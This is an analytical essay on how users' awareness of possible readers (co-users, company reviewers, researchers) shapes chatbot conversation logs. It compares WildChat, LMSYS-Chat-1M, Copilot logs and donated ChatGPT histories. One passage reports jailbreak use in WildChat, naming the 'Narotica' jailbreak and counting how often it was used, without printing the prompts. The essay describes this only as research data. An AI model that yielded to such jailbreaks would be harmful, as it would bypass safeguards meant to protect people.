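*Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examined Facebook posts that more than 300 volunteers shared with the researchers. The posts covered an average of 82 months before the volunteers joined the study and 5 months after. When they wrote the older posts, the volunteers didn't know that these researchers would read them.

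The team used participants' posts from before enrollment to forecast what they would have done had they not enrolled, and treated the difference between the forecast and their real activity as the observer effect. The study had no comparison group because anyone who enrolled in one would also have known about the data collection. Individual posting is too erratic to forecast well, so the team sorted participants into five groups by psychological traits and made a forecast for each group.

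According to Saha and colleagues' 2023 preprint, two of the groups posted 44% and 26% less often than predicted in the first two weeks, then moved back toward the predicted level. Two other groups posted 17% and 24% more than predicted over the first 100 days. People who cut back at first tended to have high cognitive ability and low neuroticism, while those who posted more tended to be high in openness.

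Most participants used fewer first-person pronouns after enrolling, which suggests that they shared less about themselves. One group wrote more about travel, food and news. In an opinion article about chatbots, Saha mentions the participants who posted less and expressed fewer emotions, but not those who posted more. In a count of total posts alone, the increases and decreases would have partly cancelled out, and the change in subject matter would not have shown.

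To check the forecasts, the team repeated the analysis with 150 random dates from before enrollment. Three groups showed no significant deviation on any date, and the other two showed one on only one or two dates. The forecasts were therefore unlikely to be wrong by chance when people joined. But something about taking part other than being observed, such as answering personality questions, might have affected what people posted. And since everyone in the study had agreed to hand over years of posts, it can't show how people who would refuse behave when watched.

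*How we browse* (2021) found less sign of an observer effect. The researchers tracked the web browsing of 31 people for two weeks and found no significant difference in the amount of browsing between the first week and the second. Only two participants said they had changed their behavior. However, the researchers had no record of how much participants browsed before installing the tracking software, so they would have missed a drop that was equal in both weeks. Two of the groups in the Facebook study cut back for about two weeks before returning toward normal. Measuring only the amount of browsing would also miss people who browsed as much as usual but avoided a few embarrassing sites.

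### What chatbot studies usually lack

Most chatbot studies have no comparison group and no record from before people's awareness changed. WildChat, for example, contains no conversations from before its users learned that their data would be shared. Companies have longer records and could check whether conversations changed abruptly after a well-publicized court case or a change in their privacy terms.

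Even then, the earlier conversations would only show what people did when they were less worried. Some Wikipedia readers presumably avoided articles about bombs long before Snowden, so they don't contribute to the drop in June 2013. A before-and-after study can estimate how much the ratio of retention probabilities, r1/r0, changed, but not how far below 1 it already was.

If questions about painkiller dependence fell by 20% after a court case, and questions about hay fever, used as a comparison, fell by the same amount, people may have been using the chatbot less overall. The analyst would still need to find subjects that normally rise and fall together but differ in how much people mind revealing them. Randomly choosing which users see a privacy notice would remove the need to find such subjects.

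Donated chat histories could serve as a baseline much like the old Facebook posts, since people wrote many of the conversations before any researcher asked for them. But they would only show how people write when they don't expect researchers to read their chats. The users may have worried all along that the company, a spouse or the police would read them.

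## Who chatbot users think may read their chats, and what they change

A person typing to a chatbot might have several readers in mind, including a spouse on the same account, a reviewer at the company and the police. The most detailed descriptions of people changing what they write come from Koreans who shared an account, usually with someone they knew. Most evidence about users who think the company may read their chats comes from surveys, which record what people believe and what they say they do.

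### Co-users of a shared account

Song and colleagues sort their interviewees' precautions into censorship, which means softening the tone or dropping the subject before writing, and concealment, which means writing what they want and then deleting or editing the thread. They also count temporary chats as concealment, although a user has to choose that mode before typing. The company may still hold concealed text for a while, but it never receives what people censored.

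One interviewee, who shared an account on the AI search service Perplexity, used "more formal, polite language" because the other users could see the exact wording. A researcher studying how politely people treat AI systems would have mistaken this for politeness toward the chatbot.

Another interviewee had seen colleagues bring ChatGPT personal worries and playful questions about their personality types. This person avoided both on an account shared with siblings and acquaintances, but added, "Even if I weren't sharing, I probably still wouldn't". If that is right, sharing the account explains little of why these topics are missing from this person's log. The person may have had some other possible reader in mind, or may simply be reserved. Interviewees can easily say who might see their chats, but they have much more difficulty knowing what they would have typed if those people couldn't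 see them.

To practice her English, a team leader polished the requests she wrote on a company account. She also deleted her chats so that colleagues wouldn't conclude that she did nothing but work or that she lacked some basic knowledge, and she kept most personal questions for her own free account. Even a copy of the company account made before she deleted anything would contain her polished English and very little about her private life.

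People who share an account can also delete chats out of courtesy. When survey respondents described the rules for their shared accounts, 57 of 91 remarks concerned privacy, and one rule was that anyone who asks a sensitive question should delete it.

Some interviewees wanted others to read their chats. One said that "part of me actually wants others to see it", and another hoped co-users would benefit from the questions and answers left in the account. Another learned from a co-user's chat: after seeing the co-user ask for text of a set length, the interviewee stopped writing "shorten it" and began asking for cuts of 30% or 50%. Song and colleagues treat this as part of the observer effect, but imitation seems a better name, since the interviewee changed after reading someone else's chat, not because others might read theirs. In a log, the change would look like the user becoming more skilled.

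Interviewees hid different things from different people. Those who shared an account with family and friends were wary of revealing trivial or overly personal details. Those who split the cost, sometimes with people they barely knew, worried more about personal data such as a birthdate. Some found it easier to share with strangers. One interviewee, whose friend had proposed sharing an account among four, thought strangers might be better because "with close friends, I became more self-conscious, almost shy". A reviewer at OpenAI or Google is also a stranger, so users may be less embarrassed about the company reading their chats than the Korean interviews suggest. But the company sometimes refers conversations to the police, which a stranger splitting the bill is unlikely to do, so someone with an incriminating question might fear the company more.

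Awareness is probably also stronger on a shared account than on a private one, where users never see a reviewer at work. The interviewees saw the titles of other people's chats every time they logged in, and most had opened some of those chats. One compared this to a mirror, because it was a reminder that the others could be looking at the interviewee's own chats too.

It is hard to say how common these behaviors are. Song and colleagues found that some interviewees censored themselves, concealed chats or wrote to impress, but they don't count how many did. They used snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others, and 16 of the 36 interviewees came through referrals. Only 20 of the 245 survey respondents shared an account with strangers. The researchers relied on self-reports and acknowledge that participants may have underreported sensitive behavior.

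### The company as a reader

People who don't share an account may still think the company can read their chats. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. The survey described ten situations, including one in which the company's staff read a user's chat history. Although 91.0% of respondents thought this possible, only 39.8% had heard of it before. So about half thought it possible but had apparently not come across the idea before the survey.

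The idea didn't alarm most of them. About a quarter chose one of the top two levels on a five-point scale of concern, compared with 52% for advertisers using health chats to target people and 63% for a leak of chat histories after a cyberattack. When these users hold something back, they may be thinking less about a curious employee than about their data reaching outsiders.

Respondents had done little to protect themselves, taking an average of 1.4 of the eight precautions listed. The most common were deleting chat history (31.3%) and removing sensitive information from prompts (27.0%). Only 7.1% had opted out of letting the company train its models on their chats, and most respondents had never heard that they could.

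These figures don't directly measure how many conversations are missing or altered. Malki and colleagues didn't ask why people deleted their chats, and some were probably just tidying up. The option to delete may also make people more candid. About three-quarters of respondents expected a deleted chat history to be permanently erased right away, and someone who plans to delete a question soon after asking it has less reason to soften it. The company's log might then briefly hold a franker question than the user would otherwise have asked.

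Some respondents described removing sensitive information by replacing names or email addresses with placeholders, which would hardly affect a count of topics. Others described rephrasing the whole prompt in general terms, which could put it in the wrong category.

ChatGPT users in the US had similar misgivings. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 of them, who rated statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Average agreement was 40 that their chats would stay private and 64 that they had privacy concerns about them. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28 points on both questions. Chatbot conversations were "sensitive" to 60% of respondents and "highly sensitive" to another 22%. The combined 82% placed chats above emails and below text messages. Yet 47% of respondents had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT,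 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read 30 short descriptions of an organization obtaining their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each case was. The researchers randomly varied who received the conversations, for what purpose, in which country and with what safeguards. Only the safeguards had a clear effect, and it was small. Respondents rated a case about 4 points less appropriate if they hadn't been told about the data collection than if they had been asked for consent. The rating fell by 2 points if personal information stayed in the chats. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a big technology company made no detectable difference.

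That seems at odds with the Korean interviews, in which people cared a great deal about who was reading. But the recipients in the experiment were all distant organizations, not people the respondents knew, such as a sister or boss. People who rate 30 similar paragraphs may also stop noticing the details. In any case, respondents were judging what others could do with existing conversations, so their ratings don't show whether they would write differently.

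### What companies tell users

Google warns Gemini users about its reviewers in the app, but ChatGPT users were less likely to find out that people may read their chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published on September 14, reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. One purpose was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

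*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, but OpenAI didn't respond until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic said that it also uses human review, but only for users who have opted in. *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that opting out at OpenAI doesn't remove earlier eligible chats.

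Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations. This is one person's guess, though it fits the British finding that most users had not heard of staff reading chats. Law360 reported a proposed class action by two users who say OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, so they presumably wrote believing that nobody would look.

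If most users were equally unaware, fear of reviewers can't have distorted ChatGPT logs much before mid-September 2026, though a general distrust of OpenAI could have. Google, however, asks Gemini users to censor themselves, so an analyst who found fewer confidential matters in Gemini's logs than in ChatGPT's might be measuring how well people follow that instruction.

The news may have made ChatGPT users more careful from that week on. *Understanding Privacy Norms* cites an analysis of 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that users became more aware of privacy after reports of security incidents. But users may have become more aware of privacy without changing what they typed to ChatGPT.

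### The objection that people disclose anyway

One objection is that privacy worries may remove little from the logs. Nearly half of the Americans had discussed their health with ChatGPT despite their doubts about privacy, and nearly three-quarters of the British users had never removed sensitive details from a prompt. Donated chat histories also show people disclosing more over time.

People may be franker with a chatbot than with a survey about chatbots. Only 6% of the Americans surveyed said that they discussed sexual or erotic subjects with ChatGPT, and the researchers note that studies of real logs have found considerably more sexual roleplay than their respondents reported. The comparison is loose because the logs came from other users.

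Worry also doesn't reliably predict behavior. Malki and colleagues found that distrust of technology companies made some respondents vigilant, while others had given up because they thought their data was already "all over the Internet". So the 82% who call chatbot conversations sensitive can't serve as an estimate of how many people hold back.

The objection counts only users who disclosed something, not those who wanted to but held back. Suppose that 47 of 100 users ask a chatbot about their health. If 50 wanted to, only 3 kept quiet, but if 80 wanted to, 33 did, and the log is missing about four in ten of the people it should contain. The survey result would be 47% in both cases. A topic as broad as health can also hide further gaps, since a man who asks about a sore knee has discussed his health even if he never mentions his drinking.

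Malki and colleagues came closer to measuring what people withhold. They asked respondents how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of information with a chatbot if it was relevant to the task. 93.4% were not at all willing to share banking details, 47.9% work content, 32.7% information about their personal life and relationships, and 20.9% their health and medical history.

These are intentions, and people may share more than they planned to when they need a useful answer. One respondent who worked hard not to share personal information complained that the replies were "too generic". Still, if only half of the people who say they would keep their relationships out of a chat actually do, a study of how people use chatbots for relationship advice would miss about a sixth of the users it is meant to describe.

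Some groups also edit more than others. Respondents aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 25 to 34 to remove sensitive information from prompts, with an odds ratio of 0.21. At that ratio, if 40% of the older group removed it, about 12% of the younger group would. A researcher comparing the two groups' chats might mistake the younger users' lighter editing for more intimate troubles. People who used chatbots for work were more likely than others to remove sensitive information, with an odds ratio of 2.36. Both ratios are rough because only 57 people in the survey had removed such information.

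The people most worried about privacy may not use chatbots at all. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 422 people in which chatbot users were generally less concerned about privacy than non-users. About half of the users were willing to stop using chatbots over problems such as data leaks. People who have already stopped, or never started, are missing from the logs.

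### Chats that turned up in search results

Mollaeefar and colleagues' own study used conversations that had become public, often to the users' surprise. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let users create a link for sharing a conversation. Search engines indexed many of the linked pages, and in August 2025 researchers found that anyone could search for them. Some contained passport numbers, medical records or employment histories. After a public backlash, the companies began working to remove the pages from search results.

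Mollaeefar and colleagues had collected more than 100,000 of these conversations that August. They used a language model to search the users' messages for private details, and found at least one in 8.1% of the 100,342 conversations they analyzed. Most were low-risk, such as an isolated mention of where someone lived. The researchers regard 8.1% as a minimum, because people had shared only chats they considered fit to show someone. In a test sample, the model also missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which human experts had found private details, although it flagged city names too often.

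Private details appeared in 7% of ChatGPT conversations, 10% of Gemini conversations and 37% of Copilot conversations. By this measure, Gemini users, who were warned about reviewers, were no more discreet than ChatGPT users. But this is weak evidence about the warning's effect, because people use the three services for different things and may have different reasons for sharing a chat.

The result most directly relevant to awareness comes from 407 long conversations, a small part of the collection, each with more than about 15,000 characters of the user's own text. The model found 1,182 private details in them, of which 709 (60%) were in the last quarter of the user's messages. Each of the earlier quarters contained between 12% and 15%.

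This pattern would appear if people began cautiously and gradually forgot that others might read their chats. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may lose awareness of privacy as a conversation deepens, much as people reveal more to each other as a friendship grows. But they say the structure of the task could explain the pattern equally well. Someone asking for help with a complaint to a landlord might describe the problem, work through several drafts, and give a name and address only when the letter is ready to send.

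The breakdown by risk fits the landlord letter somewhat better than it fits fading caution. About 65% of the low-risk details came in the last quarter, compared with 54% of the high-risk ones. If fading caution were the main cause, people would probably mention harmless details throughout and save the sensitive ones for late in the conversation.

The way the researchers measured position may also have contributed. They divided the position of the message containing a detail by the user's total number of messages. If they counted from 1, every detail in a one-message conversation would fall in the last quarter, and a two-message conversation could have no details in the first quarter. Some long conversations probably have few messages because the user pasted in whole documents.

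Even if caution does fade, it is unclear which reader these people forgot. Users can create a link to a conversation after finishing it, so many may never have had a public audience in mind while typing. They could still have forgotten about the company, or someone with access to their account, but the researchers had only the text of the chats and couldn't ask. A direct test would be to remind some users, partway through a long conversation, that people may read it, and check whether they then reveal less than users who get no reminder.

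## Public chat datasets compared with donated chat histories

People who used WildChat were told that their conversations would be collected and shared. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two free chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, which the researchers put on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but before typing anything they had to accept an agreement titled "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing" and then acknowledge a second message confirming it. The researchers recorded each conversation along with the visitor's IP address and browser details. Before publishing, they turned the IP addresses into codes and used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses. The release described in the paper covers about a year from April 2023 and contains just over a million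 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The collection later grew to 4.7 million conversations.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes another large public collection, a million conversations gathered between April and August 2023 from a website for testing models. Visitors could talk to any of 25 models, or to two at once to compare their answers, and the team published rankings of the models to keep people interested. This site was also free and required no registration, but visitors agreed to publication by accepting its terms of use, which some probably didn't read. Most of the questions were about coding and software. Someone comparing how well two models write code has little reason to discuss family problems, even in private.

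Zhao and colleagues removed personal details and kept the rest of the conversation, while Zheng and colleagues tried to leave any conversation containing such details out of LMSYS-Chat-1M. That dataset therefore probably lacks some of the most personal things its users typed, whatever they believed about who would read them.

### Taboo subjects in a log that users knew was public

WildChat contains a great many conversations on embarrassing subjects, which suggests that the prospect of publication did not scare people away from them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, report that the standard release has 3.2 million conversations and that another 1.5 million, roughly a third of the total, were removed as toxic, meaning that software judged the text to be sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise offensive. A restricted version keeps these conversations, and Kireyev (2026),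 in *RAW*, used it to study how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. An analyst who downloaded only the standard version might wrongly conclude that WildChat's users had avoided such subjects, because the people who prepared the data had removed those conversations.

In the earlier release, Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over the users' messages. At least one flagged 10.46% of messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, so the figure depends heavily on the classifier. OpenAI's classifier labeled 88.5% of the toxic messages as sexual. The share of conversations removed from the later release is higher partly because one flagged message, from either the user or the chatbot, is presumably enough to remove a whole conversation.

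In a rough comparison across collections, OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share. WildChat had the most flagged messages even though it gave its users the clearest warning. People seem to hold back much more when they choose which finished chats to share than when they agree in advance to have all their chats published. But ShareGPT's contributors had also been using a different service, possibly for different purposes.

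Anonymity probably explains much of the candor of WildChat's users. They gave no name, email address or payment card, so a stranger who read an erotic story in the published data could hardly tell who had asked for it. ChatGPT users don't expect OpenAI to publish their chats, but their account may carry their name, a partner may open it, and the company can ban it. For some purposes, users may therefore feel safer with an anonymous public log than with a private one. Many visitors may also have clicked through both of WildChat's notices without taking them in. If so, their candor shows little about how people behave when they are thinking about who might read their chats.

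Free access gave people a reason to accept the terms. About 30% of the IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. Many of these users may have had no other way to use a chatbot of this quality. That helps explain why they used this one, but not why so much of what people typed was sexual.

Some users were testing which requests the chatbot would refuse. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven popular jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and found 9,845 uses. That is far fewer than the roughly 276,000 flagged messages their percentages imply, although people can also test limits in their own words. Jailbreak use doesn't always look like testing, either. Only 211 users accounted for the 3,903 uses of one jailbreak, Narotica, an average of about 18 each, which is far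 more than someone would need just to find out whether it worked.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains better evidence that the chatbot itself matters. The share of conversations with a flagged user message was about 3% for Vicuna-13B, the site's default, and about 23% for a larger version, Vicuna-33B. The larger version produced a flagged reply in 95% of those conversations. Llama-2-13B-chat, a model with much stricter safety training, received a flagged user message in just under 3% of its conversations and produced a flagged reply in only 6% of those. Awareness of publication can't explain the sevenfold gap between the two Vicuna models, because every visitor to the site had to accept the same terms. People who wanted flagged material may have sought out a model that would supply it. A few very active users could also have produced much of the difference.

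Heavy users also shape what WildChat appears to contain. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 of its English conversations and found that over a third involved fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of very active users dominated this writing. One worked on the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations, and some users asked for variations on one story for months. Counting conversations would count such a person dozens or hundreds of times, so the proportion of taboo conversations does not measure how many people are willing to have them.

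Writing about a taboo subject is different from revealing something about oneself. An erotic story about invented characters might embarrass its author, but it doesn't tell a reader where the author works or what illness they have. The woman with her father's painkillers could ask about dependence without using a word that a toxicity classifier would flag, yet people may not want questions like hers published. WildChat shows that taboo content can persist when recording is announced, but not that people are equally willing to reveal private facts about themselves under the same conditions.

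Personal questions do seem to have been scarce there. Cheng and colleagues started with 1.8 million English conversations from the standard release and used a deliberately permissive filter to keep anything with a personal or subjective element. After closer classification of the remaining 60,376 prompts, only 18%, or about 11,000, were the kind of question they wanted to study, about the user's own life, relationships or choices. Their definition excluded plain factual questions, so many health questions would not count. An observer effect would produce this scarcity, but it would also be expected on a free site that attracted programmers and people writing stories, and the dataset offers no way to tell these explanations apart. The dataset also doesn't count the visitors who read the agreement and left.

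### Does InVivoGPT show an observer effect in WildChat?

Karnam and colleagues collected donated histories partly to avoid this problem. They recruited 300 donors through Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. The donors obtained their ChatGPT data through the right of access in European data protection law. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with a total of 825,672 turns, where a turn is one prompt and its reply.

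For comparison, the team looked for WildChat users who met the donors' minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of more than 2.6 million qualified, and the team chose 300 of them at random.

| Average | 300 heavy WildChat users | 300 InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Time from start to end of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
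| Period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

Karnam and colleagues argue that an observer effect distorts WildChat because its users know in advance that others will see their conversations. As support, they cite Saha and colleagues' study of Facebook posts, which involved no chatbots. They did not test the claim on WildChat itself. The gap between 2.6 and 6.0 turns can't be taken as a measurement of the effect because the two groups differed in many other ways.

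Saved history is one obvious reason conversation lengths could differ. The 16.6-hour average must reflect people who came back to old conversations after hours or days, since hardly anyone talks to a chatbot for that long without a break. ChatGPT makes this easy by keeping past chats in a sidebar. WildChat had no accounts, and its visitors presumably had no such list. A person with a follow-up question the next morning would then have had to start a new conversation, which would lower the number of turns per conversation even if they wrote exactly the same messages.

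A ChatGPT export shows where each conversation begins and ends, whereas Zhao and colleagues recorded separate exchanges and had to join them afterwards by comparing their text, IP addresses and browser details. If the matching failed, one long conversation would have appeared as two shorter ones.

The 300 heavy WildChat users may not be 300 people, because the dataset identifies users only by their coded IP addresses. An office or university may use one address for hundreds of people, and some addresses belong to programs that send the same request repeatedly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who also analyzed WildChat, excluded any address with more than 161 conversations because it probably belonged to a shared network. Karnam and colleagues' comparison group averaged 418 conversations per address. Hicke and Tomlinson also found large bursts of automated use from September 2024 onward, in which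 nearly identical prompts asked for translations or for lists of names in a text. Such requests typically need only one reply, so they would lower the average number of turns.

The chatbot's replies also affect conversation length. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, InVivoGPT's donors followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in about 11% of their conversations. Afterwards, the figure rose to almost 50%, and conversations with such suggestions became longer. Refusals may have the opposite effect. Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes answered and sometimes refused. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. These estimates concern risky prompts, which are common in WildChat. Karnam and colleagues did not match their two groups by model or type of request.

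Finally, the donors were paid volunteers from the United States and four European countries, while WildChat was open to anyone. The payment affected who took part, but it can't have changed how the donors wrote, since almost all of the conversations already existed when they heard about the study.

The number of turns is a poor measure of candor, because a user can describe a drinking problem in a single message or write 20 messages about a spreadsheet without revealing anything personal. Running the same classifier for personal details on both datasets would be more informative. Karnam and colleagues ran one only on the donated chats, where they found personal data in 35% of conversations. The share of donors who disclosed anything personal rose from between 60% and 70% in the early months to more than 90% later. Donors may have become more trusting, or they may have used ChatGPT more, which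 gives even a cautious person more chances to mention something personal.

### WildChat and ordinary Copilot use

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with the logs of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, which are closer to ordinary use. To limit automated traffic, they used only WildChat conversations from before September 2024. They deliberately sampled Copilot users at every level of activity, from people who used it once to people who used it on 50 or more days.

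WildChat's users most resembled the most active Copilot users in the subjects they discussed. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix of subjects, WildChat was 0.19 from the most active Copilot users and 0.28 from the least active. Even the least active WildChat users used the chatbot for rather specialized purposes. Creative writing made up 21.6% of their conversations, compared with 3.5% for the least active Copilot users, and programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%.

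Harmless subjects are useful for judging the observer effect. Travel accounted for 3.2% of conversations among the least active Copilot users but only 0.6% among the least active WildChat users. Shopping accounted for 1.7% in Copilot and 0.6% in WildChat. Few people would be ashamed to have a stranger read their question about flights, so the shortage of travel questions is ordinary selection bias. People planning a vacation probably rarely look for a chatbot on a site for software developers. If selection alone can make a harmless subject five times rarer in one log than in another, a fivefold difference in questions about debt or depression would not be convincing evidence of self-censorship.

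The Copilot logs aren't a record of private behavior either. Microsoft's users had not agreed to publication, but they could have suspected that the company would analyze their chats, as it did. Any caution common to both sets of users would not show up in this comparison of a company's log with a public one.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users as a group wrote increasingly complex messages over the six-month study, but individuals changed much less. Most of the shift came from newcomers whose habits differed from those of earlier users. If WildChat messages became more guarded or more open after a news story, a researcher would therefore need to check whether the same people had changed or different people had arrived. Coded IP addresses are poorly suited to this, because one person's address can change and several people can share one.

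### What donated histories add and what they miss

Donated histories let researchers follow one account for years. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 449 of these donors, they compared the first three months of activity with the last three, typically about 20 months apart, so newcomers can't account for any change. The share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of these donors.

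The level of expressive use is much less certain than the rise. When one of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the classifier had called expressive belonged in that category. Many of the others were requests with a lot of personal background, so the rise may partly reflect people giving ChatGPT more context when asking for help.

That would still be a form of disclosure, and people seem to do it because the answers they want depend on personal details. One researcher read 400 conversations that the classifier had labeled expressive and found that nearly all contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. The main strength of data donation is that these users wrote to get help, mostly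 before the researchers began recruiting.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the exports as complete, but deleted and temporary chats are presumably missing. Neither they nor Karnam and colleagues discuss this gap, so its size is unknown. It could be large, since nearly a third of respondents to Malki and colleagues' British survey had deleted chat history. If people mostly delete chats that embarrass them, donated histories will lack the chats that matter most for studying observer effects.

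People also decide whether to donate at all. Cheng and colleagues, unusually, report how many dropped out. Of the 932 people who started their survey on Prolific, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations. Only 52 of those 139 (37%) finished the study. The other 87 may have looked through their old chats and decided not to share them, or they may have forgotten, since they had to request their data, wait a day or more for it to arrive and then come back to upload it. Karnam and colleagues, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, report how many people donated but not how many saw the offer and declined.

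For donated data, the retention probability is therefore a product of three chances:

retention probability = w · k · d

Here w is the chance that a person writes the conversation despite its possible readers, k is the chance that they keep it until they export their history, and d is the chance that they then donate it. If researchers ask for chats written before the study, the study can't lower w, but what people delete and what they decline to donate can each distort the sample further.

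Suppose, with invented figures, that w and k are both 0.8 for sensitive conversations and 0.95 for others, and that d is 0.10 for sensitive conversations and 0.15 for others because people with more to hide donate less often. If 2% of the conversations people would have had in private are sensitive, just under 1% of the donated ones will be. A company that analyzed its own log before anyone deleted anything would find about 1.7%. If the same people used a public chatbot instead, and its warning cut w to 0.5 for sensitive conversations only, about 1.1% of the public log would be sensitive, which is slightly closer to the true 2% than the donated histories are. With other figures the order could be reversed. Donated histories can therefore give a worse estimate of how common a sensitive subject is, even if each conversation in them is more natural than those in a public log.

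Recruitment also introduces selection bias. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found donors through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and many were students. Earning money online was among the five most common topics in India and Pakistan, and the researchers suspect that recruiting through Clickworker inflated its share.

Donated histories may be more candid than public logs, but they are also harder to share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered publishing the donated conversations, as WildChat's creators had done with theirs, but decided against it. WildChat holds single sessions from anonymous visitors, whereas a donated history covers years of someone's life, and its details can identify the person even after a program has removed the names. The donors had also agreed to research, not to publication. The team released a label for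 each conversation, with the month and the donor's age, gender and country, and will let academic researchers apply to see some of the text. Outsiders can download a million WildChat conversations and check a claim for themselves, but they can't easily do that with the donated histories.

### Comparing what people report with what they typed

Cheng and colleagues asked for even less. Their donors uploaded their histories to a tool in which a language model labeled each message, then gave the researchers only the labels. This may reassure people who would never let a stranger read their chats, but it means the researchers can't go back to the text when a label looks wrong. They had tested the labeling on 219 messages and found substantial agreement with two experts, and 51 of the 52 donors accepted the analysis of their own chats as accurate.

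The labels recorded whether people asked the chatbot to settle personal matters for them. A user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" leaves the decision to the chatbot, while one who asks for ways to identify fitness goals keeps it. Other labels distinguished asking for a verdict on someone's behavior from asking how different people might see it, and asking for a finished text from asking for edits to a draft. The 52 donors supplied labels for 140,834 messages.

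Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent use. Across the group, asking the chatbot to decide came fourth in the self-reports but first in the logs. Asking it to lay out different considerations came second in the self-reports and second to last in the logs. The results surprised 35 of the 52 donors, including one who wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

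Cheng and colleagues conclude that people often don't notice how much they rely on AI in this way. The participants' surprise supports this conclusion, since people who had knowingly hidden their habits would have had less reason to be surprised. Social desirability bias may still have played a part. The researchers tried to avoid it by never mentioning possible harms, but they described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves in the second. Some of the gap may also come from the definitions, because the labels capture how people phrase a question and not how much weight they give to the reply. Someone who types "what should I do?" and then thinks hard about the answer could honestly call that help with working things out.

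Even so, a survey alone would have given a misleading picture of how these people used chatbots. Public logs gave a more accurate one. In more than 90% of WildChat questions about understanding people or judging behavior, users asked the chatbot for an answer rather than for possibilities to consider, and the donated histories showed a similar pattern. In both, users also asked the chatbot to interpret situations more often over time. Knowing in advance that their chats will be published may affect whether people raise a personal matter more than how they phrase the question, but the two groups of users differ too much to settle this.

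People phrase their messages differently depending on who they think will reply. In an experiment by the same team, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with either an AI or what they thought was another participant. The partner was always a language model. People asked for a verdict, a decision or a finished text in 20.0% of their messages to the AI, but in only 11.1% of those to the supposed human. The researchers acknowledge that the model's imitation of a person may have contributed to the difference. As in the experiment with the virtual human, the supposed human was a live partner rather than someone who would read the conversation later. But if picturing a human reader makes people even slightly more reluctant to ask outright for a decision, researchers who study logs from users expecting such readers will underestimate how much people rely on chatbots in private.

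Donating chats can also change what people write afterwards. After seeing the analysis of their chats, 19 of the 52 donors said they intended to rely less on AI for decisions and judgments, and 6 planned to tell it less about themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they followed through. If some did, a second request to the same people a year later would collect conversations from users who had already seen their habits charted and might expect to again.

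## What is removed before OpenAI studies ChatGPT use

OpenAI already has its users' conversations, so its studies don't depend on who volunteers to donate a chat history, and they cover far more people than any donated collection. But the company leaves out some users and conversations before analyzing the data, and a few of those exclusions probably depend on how much people worry about their chats being read.

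The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later used the same title for their study of donated chats. Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled messages that people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI turned this work into a regular series of statistics called Signals. The latest update, described in *Signals individual data*, covers July 2024 to September 2026. Like the paper, Signals leaves out business accounts, so it probably understates use at work.

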